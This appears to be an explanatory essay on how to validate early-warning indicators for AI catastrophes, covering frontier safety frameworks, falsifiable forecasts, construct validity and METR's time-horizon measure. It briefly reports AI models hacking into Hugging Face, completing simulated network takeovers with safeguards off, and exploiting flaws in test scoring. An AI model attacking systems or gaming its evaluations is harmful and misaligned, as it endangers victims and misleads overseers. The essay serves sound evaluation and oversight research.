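# Validating early-warning indicators for AI events that have never occurred

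## What a warning indicator is and why these are hard to check

An early-warning indicator is a measurement used to judge whether a particular event has become more likely. The event it should warn of is its *target event*. Forecasters watch river levels for signs of floods and ground tremors for signs of volcanic eruptions. AI companies now use such indicators too, and their target events include someone using an AI model to help carry out a very damaging cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Other forecasters look for signs of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economic and social life about as much as industrialisation did.

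Validating an indicator means checking whether its warnings are reliable. The usual method is to compare them with past events of the same kind. Catastrophic misuse of AI and transformative AI have never occurred, so validating an indicator for either requires other evidence.

### Checking a warning against a record

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, give flood risk as their example of a field where checking works, because flood records show whether a model's predictions came true. An imaginary town will do to show the bookkeeping. A gauge stands upstream, and the town issues a warning whenever the water there reaches 4 metres. That level is the *alert threshold*. High water takes about nine hours to travel from the gauge to the town, and this interval between warning and event is the *lead time*.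 Clearing the low-lying streets takes four hours, so the town gives the gauge credit for a warning only if it came at least four hours ahead of the water. Suppose that the records cover 400 storms:

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 38 | 56 |
| No warning | 2 | 342 | 344 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The *hit rate* is the share of floods that had a warning beforehand (18 of 20, or 90%). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of flood-free storms in which the town issued a warning (38 of 380, or 10%). Those 380 flood-free storms are the *negative cases*. The hit rate means very little without them, because a town that sounded its siren in every storm would have a hit rate of 100%.

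The town has to choose the threshold. A threshold of 3.5 metres might catch all 20 floods but raise the number of false alarms from 38 to 114. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a needless evacuation does compared with a flooded street. The hit rate is also easy to misread as the chance that a warning will be followed by a flood. Only 18 of the original 56 warnings, about one in three, came before a flood, because flood-free storms are 19 times as common as floods. Bayes' rule is the general formula for this calculation.

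### Taking the outcomes away

If the record contained no floods, the first column would be empty and the hit rate would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Using the gauge more carefully would not change that.

Negative cases are hard to identify too. If somebody warns of an AI catastrophe and none has happened yet, the warning may be a false alarm or just early, and nobody can tell which unless it came with a deadline. People also act on warnings. If a company tightens its safeguards after an alert and nothing terrible follows, the alert may have been wrong, or it may have prompted the change that prevented harm. Flood warnings are easy to score in large part because evacuating a street does not affect the river. Forecasts about AI do affect what they predict, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario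 Analysis*, because they attract money and talent and prompt regulation. The report's precedent is Moore's law, a forecast of steady progress in computer chips that began as an observation and that chipmakers then adopted as a planning target.

Jackson and colleagues describe the underlying problem as circular. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without checking it against outcomes, but waiting for those outcomes defeats the purpose of the model, which is to help people avoid them. Near misses might have helped, but there are few good records of them. Even in cybersecurity, which has more data than most areas of AI risk, estimates of damage vary widely between sources.

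The workshop did not resolve this circularity. Jackson and colleagues partly answer it by arguing that risk assessment is meant to give decision makers enough information to act reasonably under uncertainty, not to predict perfectly. This is fair, and it lowers the standard an indicator must meet. But an indicator with no connection to its target event still doesn't help anyone act reasonably, and people would ordinarily discover that the connection is missing by comparing the indicator with outcomes.

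Human forecasters are no better placed than models to predict AI events that have never occurred. No forecaster has a track record on artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example, because it is a one-time event that has not happened yet. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasters can build a record on precise, short-term questions, such as whether an AI system will score above 90% on a certain exam by a certain year, but skill at those may not carry over to a vague question about a distant date. Sarma and colleagues also cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like past forecasts that had already failed.

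The full table would have measured *predictive validity*, which is how well an indicator's values forecast the target event. *Construct validity* is how well a measurement captures the property it is named after. If leaves jam the float in the gauge, its reading no longer reflects the height of the water, so it lacks construct validity. If the float moves freely but the town's floods mostly come from a different stream, the gauge measures the water accurately but has poor predictive validity.

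AI tests can fail in both ways. As an example of the first, Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could guess missing answer options in a widely used multiple-choice exam 57% of the time. This suggests it may have seen the questions in training, so its score may partly reflect memory rather than knowledge of the subject. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the second problem in biology tests. The multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that an attacker would need but that is not sufficient to cause harm, and the company calls model evaluations "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where the work takes practical laboratory skill. For more direct evidence, Google also looked at early results from a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the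 internet.

Researchers can study an indicator's construct validity before any catastrophe occurs. Even if they do this well, they still won't know whether the indicator can forecast anything, but they may be tempted to treat the indicator as validated.

### What "never occurred" can mean

People who say that an AI catastrophe has never occurred can mean quite different things. The evidence left for checking a warning indicator depends on which meaning they intend.

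Some events have never happened, even on a small scale. A town below a new dam, for example, has no history of dam failures to consult. The same is true of AGI and of the harms that might follow if AI took over AI research. Google described its scenarios for these harms as abstract, uncertain and "lacking any historical data". It declined to estimate the effects in numbers and instead set its thresholds by overall judgement.

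Other events have happened only on a small scale. The river has often flooded the meadows but has never come over the embankment. In 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was real but far short of a catastrophe, and OpenAI mentioned it when describing the abilities of a later model. Small cases like these give researchers something to test an indicator against, but it is unclear whether the large event would be a bigger version of the small ones or have a different cause. Heavy rain floods the meadows, but the embankment may give way because rabbits have tunnelled through it, and records of past floods would not help predict that. Records of the small cases are also poor. According to Jackson and colleagues, the public lists that track software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part.

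Some events, such as large cyberattacks, have happened at full scale, but in a world that has since changed. Their records can mislead, as old flood records do once builders have paved the upper valley and rain runs off in hours rather than days. In preparing its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, Google studied at least ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years. It went through each with one or two specialists, split it into seven phases from reconnaissance to the attackers' final actions, and estimated what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. This seems a sensible way to use old cases, but the estimates of what AI could automate rest on expert judgement because the historical record covers only attacks made by humans. Jackson and colleagues also expect data on attacks made without AI to grow scarce as attackers adopt it, leaving less of a baseline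 for measuring what AI adds.

### Decisions already depend on these indicators

Companies already use warning indicators, even though these problems remain unsolved. The clearest example is Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which tests its models under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The latest version on Google DeepMind's list is 3.1, published on 17 April 2026.

The framework centres on "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google uses "early warning evaluations", tests of specific dangerous abilities, to estimate how near a model is to each level. It also sets an alert threshold slightly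 below each critical level, and this threshold may draw on expert assessment as well as test results. Once a model crosses the threshold, a later model might reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment.

When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans consist mainly of safeguards. If Google judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may instead include moving the threshold.

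In the first edition, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The warning had to give enough lead time to cover the gap between two rounds of tests. Version 3.1 ties full assessments to the first external release of a new frontier model and to later versions with materially greater abilities. The lead time therefore depends on how much more capable the next model is, which is hard to know in advance. To allow for this, Google reserves the option to test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress speeds up.

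Google applied the scheme to Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in an older set of hacking tests, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had met the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, so it cleared the model for release and kept its safeguards in place. Two earlier models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had already met an alert threshold for the same risk.

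Those alerts don fit neatly into the flood table as false alarms or anything else, because Google defines an alert as meaning that a model may reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future", and that period had not ended. Two links also need checking, one from the test score to the critical level and one from the critical level to actual harm. Evidence on the first link can accumulate because later models either reach the level or don't, although Google makes that determination itself and relies partly on the same tests. The second link has no outcomes to check against, so a company could become very good at predicting its own capability ratings and still not know whether those ratings predict harm.

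The stakes of such judgements have grown. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had rated earlier models "High", one step lower. In September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public over safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

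Regulation has also begun to rely on these documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give regulators a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They measure written commitments, so a low score does not prove that a company's indicators fail. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Even with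 a complete record of outcomes, no one could determine whether a warning based on such a threshold had come true.

When there are no outcomes to test an indicator against, five substitutes can supply some evidence. Researchers can test the indicator on earlier AI milestones, which have known dates. They can check what it would have shown before past jumps in AI capability, using only the data available at the time. They can produce sudden changes on purpose in small-scale experiments and see whether any signal comes first. They can argue from mechanism, setting out the steps that lead from the indicator to the event and looking for evidence on each one. Finally, forecasters can register predictions and the scoring rule before the results exist.

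## Writing the warning as a claim that can turn out wrong

All five substitutes need a definite claim. "Models are getting dangerously good at hacking" is too vague because it has no deadline and does not say what would count as dangerous, so no result could show it was wrong.

A testable version of the warning might run as follows:

> Once a model completes a named simulated network unaided in at least half its runs, there is a 30% chance that, within 18 months, investigators will publicly conclude that AI agents carried out most of an attack costing over $1 billion. Otherwise the chance is 5%.

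The figures are illustrative. What matters is the form, which has five parts:

| Part | In the hacking claim |
|---|---|
| Measurement, and who takes it | Share of runs in which a model completes the network without human help, as measured by a named testing body |
| Alert threshold | At least half the runs |
| Target event, with a rule for deciding whether it happened | A public finding, by a body on a list fixed in advance, that AI agents did most of the work in an attack costing over $1 billion |
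| Time window | 18 months from publication of the test result |
| Two probabilities | 30% after a crossing, 5% without one |

### Settling the details

A warning needs to specify how the test will be run as well as which test will be used. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare results on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model completed it in 3 of 10 runs according to an April 2026 report, and in 6 of 10 according to a later evaluation. If the alert threshold were half the runs, only the later result would exceed it. Results also depend on how much computing the tester uses. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million (tokens are the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues therefore want testers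 to fix the budget, the software around the model and the number of runs beforehand.

Their own proposed threshold shows why it helps to test a rule on hypothetical results before publishing it. They want an alert as soon as a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero, but not because of a single lucky run. So they require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for a success rate estimated from few trials, to be above zero. But a single success always lifts the lower end above zero (to about 0.25% with one success in ten runs), so one lucky run would trigger the alert.

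The forecaster must also choose the network. An obvious candidate is Zero Energy, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It imitates a company network whose design passed through a security review, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get from them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. If a forecaster names Zero Energy today, a model has already crossed the threshold, so only the 30% can still be tested. Testing the 5% as well would require a network that no model has yet solved.

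The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a good template for defining the target event. This forecasting question covered attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries before 1 July 2026. Its rules listed the 19 countries, the kinds of organisation whose attribution would count, and examples of sufficient disruption, such as a two-hour outage or losses above $1 million. They excluded spying that disrupted nothing, blocked attacks, and shutdowns that defenders ordered as a precaution. No qualifying attack happened, and the forecasters' final combined estimate was 4%.

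Those rules would be too loose for the hacking claim, since AI-written phishing messages could be enough to make an attack "AI-enabled". The word "mostly" refers to AI's share of the work, so the claim could require a published estimate above 50%. The background to the RAND question includes a precedent for such an estimate, Anthropic's 2025 report that AI had carried out roughly 80–90% of a spying campaign.

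The $1 billion figure has precedents too. California's SB 53 uses it in defining catastrophic risk, and the AI company xAI uses it, alongside 100 deaths, in defining catastrophic misuse, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). But costs are hard to establish. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry, a self-spreading program that damaged computers worldwide in 2017, cost about $1 billion. If a similar event happened again, whether it met the threshold would depend on whose estimate the judge used. The claim should therefore name the estimator, or a rule for combining estimates, and a date for the final figure.

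The hacking claim's deadline applies to the attribution, so an attack in month 17 that investigators explain in month 20 does not count. That is harsh, but it gives the question a closing date that everyone knows. The 5% forecast also needs a starting date, because it applies before any model has crossed the threshold. The forecaster can start that window on the day the claim appears. If a model crosses the threshold partway through, the 5% forecast lapses and a new window opens at 30%. An attack before any crossing counts as a miss for the indicator.

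### Why one probability is not enough

The 30% would not be enough on its own, because a $1 billion attack might be just as likely without a crossing. In that case, the test result would be no reason for anyone to change their estimate of the risk. The flood gauge was useful because a flood followed about a third of its warnings but only 0.6% of the storms without one.

Published forecasts often give just one number. In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage by 2050. This forecast has a deadline and a reasonably clear event, but no indicator to watch.

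Halstead and Righetti came closer to the full form. They asked cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records for the chance that a data-destroying worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Respondents answered once assuming that AI stopped improving, and once assuming that a study had found that 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone with AI's help, could write a top-grade exploit in three months. The experts' median rose from the first answer to 41% in the second, a 3.5-fold increase. The forecasters' median tripled to 15%. Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave of the survey, so the exact values deserve little weight. Halstead and Righetti also had respondents assume that anyone could download the models and that the models had no safeguards. A claim that leaves out such conditions can seem to fail because a company kept its model private.

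The second probability must be the chance of the event *without* a crossing, and it is easy to substitute the overall chance by mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a particular test. But the 0.3% already includes the possibility that AI would pass. If *q* is the chance of passing and *x* the risk if AI does not pass, then

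0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *x*.

If *q* is 10%, *x* is about 0.17%, so passing the test would multiply the risk by nine rather than five. If *q* is above 20%, *x* would have to be negative, so the two forecasts could not both be right. These are group medians, so the calculation is only a rough check on what any one expert believed. Most participants expected AI to pass only after 2030, but an OpenAI model matched the virologists by April 2025, and the 1.5% then became the relevant forecast.

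### Why the prediction should be risky

The demand for claims that can fail owes much to the philosopher Karl Popper, who called vague prophecy a "typical soothsayer's trick". In *Science* (1957), Popper recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler explained it at once by his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had not seen the child. Popper came to think that a theory able to explain any behaviour gained no support from explaining this one. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse, and photographs could have shown that they were not. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who did not know the theory would have expected to fail.

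Some predictions run a greater risk of being wrong than others. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, imagines a theory of climate that predicts rain at some time next April. Nobody would be impressed if that came true, or if the theory correctly predicted more rain in April than in May. Correctly naming the seven days it will rain would be much more impressive, and giving the amounts would be better still. Meehl, a psychologist, complained that his colleagues mostly tested theories by checking whether two groups differed at all, which they nearly always do. "Criminals will use AI in more attacks next year" is a similarly weak prediction.

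Meehl also explains how even a precise prediction can escape refutation. A prediction depends on assumptions about the instruments and the test conditions as well as on the theory, so a failure shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. If a model beats the network and 18 months pass with no reported attack, the forecaster can blame the network's lack of human defenders or suggest that the victims hid an attack. Either explanation might be true. Popper's rules, as Meehl describes them, require theorists to say before the research what would count as a strong reason to reject the theory. Meehl adds that doubtful assumptions make this hard to do in the social sciences. A forecaster who makes the hacking claim can at least list such excuses in advance and decide which would void the forecast.

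Mayo (2025), a philosopher of statistics, applies the same idea to tests in *Severe Testing*. Data support a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have exposed the claim's flaws if it had any. Suppose the hacking test is useless and the chance of a $1 billion attack is 5% whatever models score. An attack soon after a crossing would then be surprising, so it would be real support for the claim if it happened. When there is no crossing, the absence of an attack also fits the claim, but it would be 95% likely even if the hacking test were useless. Forecasters who count such periods as successes are therefore citing very weak evidence.

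### When a probability counts as wrong

A 30% chance is compatible with both an attack and no attack, so strictly speaking, neither outcome can refute the hacking claim. The same is true in most of science, where falsification is, as Mayo puts it, "nearly always statistical". Researchers reject a hypothesis when the results would have been very improbable if it were true.

Scoring is one way to hold a forecaster to a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the attack happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Over many forecasts, stating the true chances gives the best average. If the real chance is 5%, a forecaster who keeps saying 30% will average 0.11, while one who says 5% will average about 0.05.

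A *likelihood ratio* compares two hypotheses directly. It is the probability of the outcome if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. After a crossing, the hacking claim and the view that the test is useless compare like this:

| | Attack within 18 months | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the claim is right | 30% | 70% |
| Probability if the test is useless | 5% | 95% |
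| Likelihood ratio | 6 | 0.74 |

Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should give the claim a probability of 86% after an attack and 42% after a quiet window. Each quiet window therefore counts only slightly against the claim. It would take ten independent quiet windows, or 15 years if they ran end to end, to bring the odds to about 21 to 1 against it. Forecasters will learn sooner whether their method works if they make many such claims about different events.

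Mayo warns against relying on the ratio alone. It is the same whether someone wrote the hypothesis before seeing the data or tailored it afterwards, and a tailored hypothesis can always be made to fit. The ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis chosen. If the rival put the chance of an attack at 15%, an attack would favour the hacking claim by a factor of only 2.

### Common faults in specifications

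When a warning has no time window, people always respond to a quiet year by saying that the attack hasn't happened yet. A very distant deadline is little better in practice, because people may have to wait decades to learn anything from a forecast for 2050, even if it is testable.

Forecasters sometimes define the event by the indicator. If "dangerous" just means "passes the hacking test", the warning can't be wrong. The indicator can also be defined by the harm it is meant to predict. Google's critical level for cyberattacks is defined partly by added expected harm, so "reaching this level raises the risk" is true by definition. A simple check is whether a judge who had never seen the indicator's value could decide if the event had happened. The definition also shouldn't change as data come in. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) at first dated the arrival of an ability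 in small AI models by when a training run reached half of its own maximum score. One outlier late in a run could raise that maximum and so move the date. After the rule failed twice, Howe replaced it with a fixed score.

The usual sign that someone chose a threshold after seeing the data is an excellent fit to the past with no dated record of the choice. If an analyst looks through 20 unrelated test scores, each with a 5% chance of having jumped by luck just before a known attack, there is a 64% chance that at least one did, and that one will look like a discovery. Anterola and colleagues placed their lowest threshold where models had just begun to complete the 32-step network. This may be a sensible place for extra safeguards, but those early completions can't also count as evidence that the threshold works. Howe's rule was to choose thresholds on one set of training runs and score them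 on others.

A judge with a stake in the outcome is easiest to spot when the specification describes a process instead of a condition. Stelling and colleagues gave one company's framework 0% for quantitative thresholds. The framework left experts in the company's own governance process to deliberate over whether a model had crossed a threshold. Even honest experts would find it hard to ignore how a "yes" would harm their employer. The hacking claim has the same weakness if the company whose model took part in an attack decides how much of the work the model did. A security firm that sells protection against AI attacks has an incentive to overstate the model's share. It is safer to appoint an outside panel before the window opens and to publish the rule it must apply.

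## Checking what the indicator measures

A forecaster can specify every detail of the hacking claim and still rely on a test that requires different skills from a real attack. The next step is to check the test's construct validity.

### An idea from psychology

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested AI, because many of the properties they study, such as anxiety, can't be measured directly to check a test's scores. To get around this, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that researchers write down what their theory implies about the property, including what causes it and which other measurements should rise with it. They called this web of connections a nomological network. If exams make students anxious, for example, scores on an anxiety test should rise in exam week. If they don't, the test may be bad, the theory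 may be wrong, or the researchers may have run the study badly.

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, so nobody can validate a test once and for all. A maths test that works well for sorting pupils into classes may be a poor way to choose engineers. Messick also named two basic faults. A test can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant, as when long word problems make a maths test partly a test of reading.

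*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces these ideas back to Cronbach and Meehl and argues for applying psychologists' formal measurement models to AI test results. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models). According to the summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence for their construct validity.

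A sensible first check is whether the tasks cover the important parts of the property (content). The next two are whether the indicator agrees with other measures of the same property, and whether it is simply measuring something else (discrimination). The last is whether the result stays stable when analysts make different but equally reasonable choices.

### How METR turns test results into hours

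METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes an indicator called the *time horizon*, which has had all of these checks. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Sarma and colleagues suggest it as one of the measures to watch for sudden progress.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If *t* is the length of a task, the model's chance of success is

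*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

The fit chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 80% and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

Setting *h* to 12 hours and *β* to 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and gives an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. Anyone who cites "a 12-hour horizon" in a warning therefore has to give the success rate too.

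Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the time horizon does not measure how long an AI system works. The 50% success rate also does not mean that a model has an even chance on every task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR looked at its results on tasks of similar length, it always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

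### Whether the tasks cover the right work

From January 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, which are a narrow sample of the work people do. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all have clear goals and automatic scoring.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's set of tasks is too narrow to be informative. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, rarely penalize a single mistake, and take place in settings that don't change while the model works. METR rated the tasks for "messiness", and in its original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin also objects to METR's measurements of how long the tasks take humans. METR paid its testers by the hour, which gave most of them a reason to work slowly despite bonuses for speed. On a set of problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were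 5 to 18 times faster than the outside testers.

METR accepts much of this. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and thinks people who know the project would probably need less time. It also reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of software scoring it. But METR found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, even though the horizons were very different. If every task length were wrong by the same factor, the growth rate would not change.

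Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven. Specialists may save more time on long tasks than on short ones, in which case the true growth is slower than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, raises a possible bias in the other direction. If stronger engineers did the harder tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short and the true growth is faster. METR had not released the data needed to test this.

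These criticisms are a good reason not to read "12 hours" as a day and a half of an employee's work. But a test can rank models and track their progress even if its units are wrong, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that we learn almost nothing from the benchmark.

### Agreement with other measures, and discrimination

Two tests of the same ability should give similar results, but tests that share a bias will also agree, even if all of them are misleading. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers and where AI companies have focused their training, so their agreement may not reflect progress in other work.

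Comparing the indicator with real work is a more demanding test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's time-horizon trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by the trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam extrapolated those horizons from scores on a different index, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Even so, a gap that large makes it risky to use the time horizon as a direct estimate of what AI can do in an office.

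Discrimination is harder to establish, because strong models tend to do better at almost everything. A score might rise with general ability and have little to do with task length specifically. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined this using METR's results for 26 AI systems. They used the record of which systems solved each task to estimate how hard it was for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes humans.

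The time people take on a task predicted its difficulty well over the whole range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. Human time may also predict difficulty poorly in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding of a low correlation on video-understanding tasks and another group's similar result for a broad range of paid work.

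They also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). This suggests that METR's graph tracks overall ability on these tasks well, and that the doubtful step is the conversion into hours. That step is unnecessary for a warning based only on which models are stronger, but a warning based on AI being able to carry out a week-long project relies on it.

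Nguyen and Fithian explain that METR fits its logistic curves without using release dates, so the fit can't make horizons grow steadily over time unless the models' results improve in that way. This counts against some critics' suspicion that the logistic curve itself produces the exponential trend. METR adds that an exponential trend fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. The critics are right that the scale matters, though. Because task lengths are spread out logarithmically, solving a few more long tasks multiplies a model's horizon, and the size of each step depends partly on which tasks METR included.

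### Stability under other reasonable analyses

In March 2026 METR published a study of how far its results depended on such choices. Its existing confidence intervals, which mainly reflect the choice of tasks, often ran from half the estimate to double it. For Opus 4.6 the range was wider still, from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports. METR then changed other parts of the analysis:

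| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min; most models move by 5–10% |
| Use a different success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |

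When METR altered the data to improve Opus 4.6's results, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve and make it reach 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the horizon. A model can therefore, in principle, get better and move further from an alert threshold based on the horizon.

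The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody had completed a task under timed conditions, researchers estimated its length, which was even less precise. This matters most for the longest tasks. METR's January 2026 expansion of its suite raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only 5 of the 31.

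The growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, whereas a consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the tasks had a larger effect on the doubling time. With the bigger suite, METR's estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

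These figures imply an error in the timing of a warning. If horizons double every 131 days, a twofold error in a horizon makes the estimated date when it crosses a threshold more than four months too early or too late. That may not matter for a warning meant to come three years ahead, but it would make a three-month warning useless.

### How a valid measure expires

An indicator can pass all these checks and stop working later. The most obvious cause is saturation, when the best models solve nearly everything in the test. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Such a measurement can still show that a model has passed a lower threshold, but it gives little information about how far the model is past that threshold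 or which of two strong models is more capable.

Replacing a saturated test is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost a million dollars. METR nevertheless released an update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes it as evidence that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but were weaker where the work took judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the tests useful. The new tasks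 partly fix the old suite's narrow content, but horizons from the two suites may not be comparable.

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Witkin points out that about a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of METR's suite had public solutions. METR made a sensible check by comparing results on public and private tasks, and found little difference for most models. Opus 4.6 showed a large drop, which came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is unusually good at that type of task, and that a few tasks can change the result a lot. A gap between public and private scores is therefore a reason to investigate, but does not prove contamination. Sarma and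 colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and regularly writing new ones.

Companies can also optimise for a measure without seeing its questions. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. AI companies train models heavily on coding problems that software can check, and METR's original tasks are of the same kind. The improvement in coding may be real, but it becomes a worse guide to abilities that the companies have trained less. Models may also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. METR removed or rewrote some tasks partly for this reason, and its staff review suspicious runs by hand.

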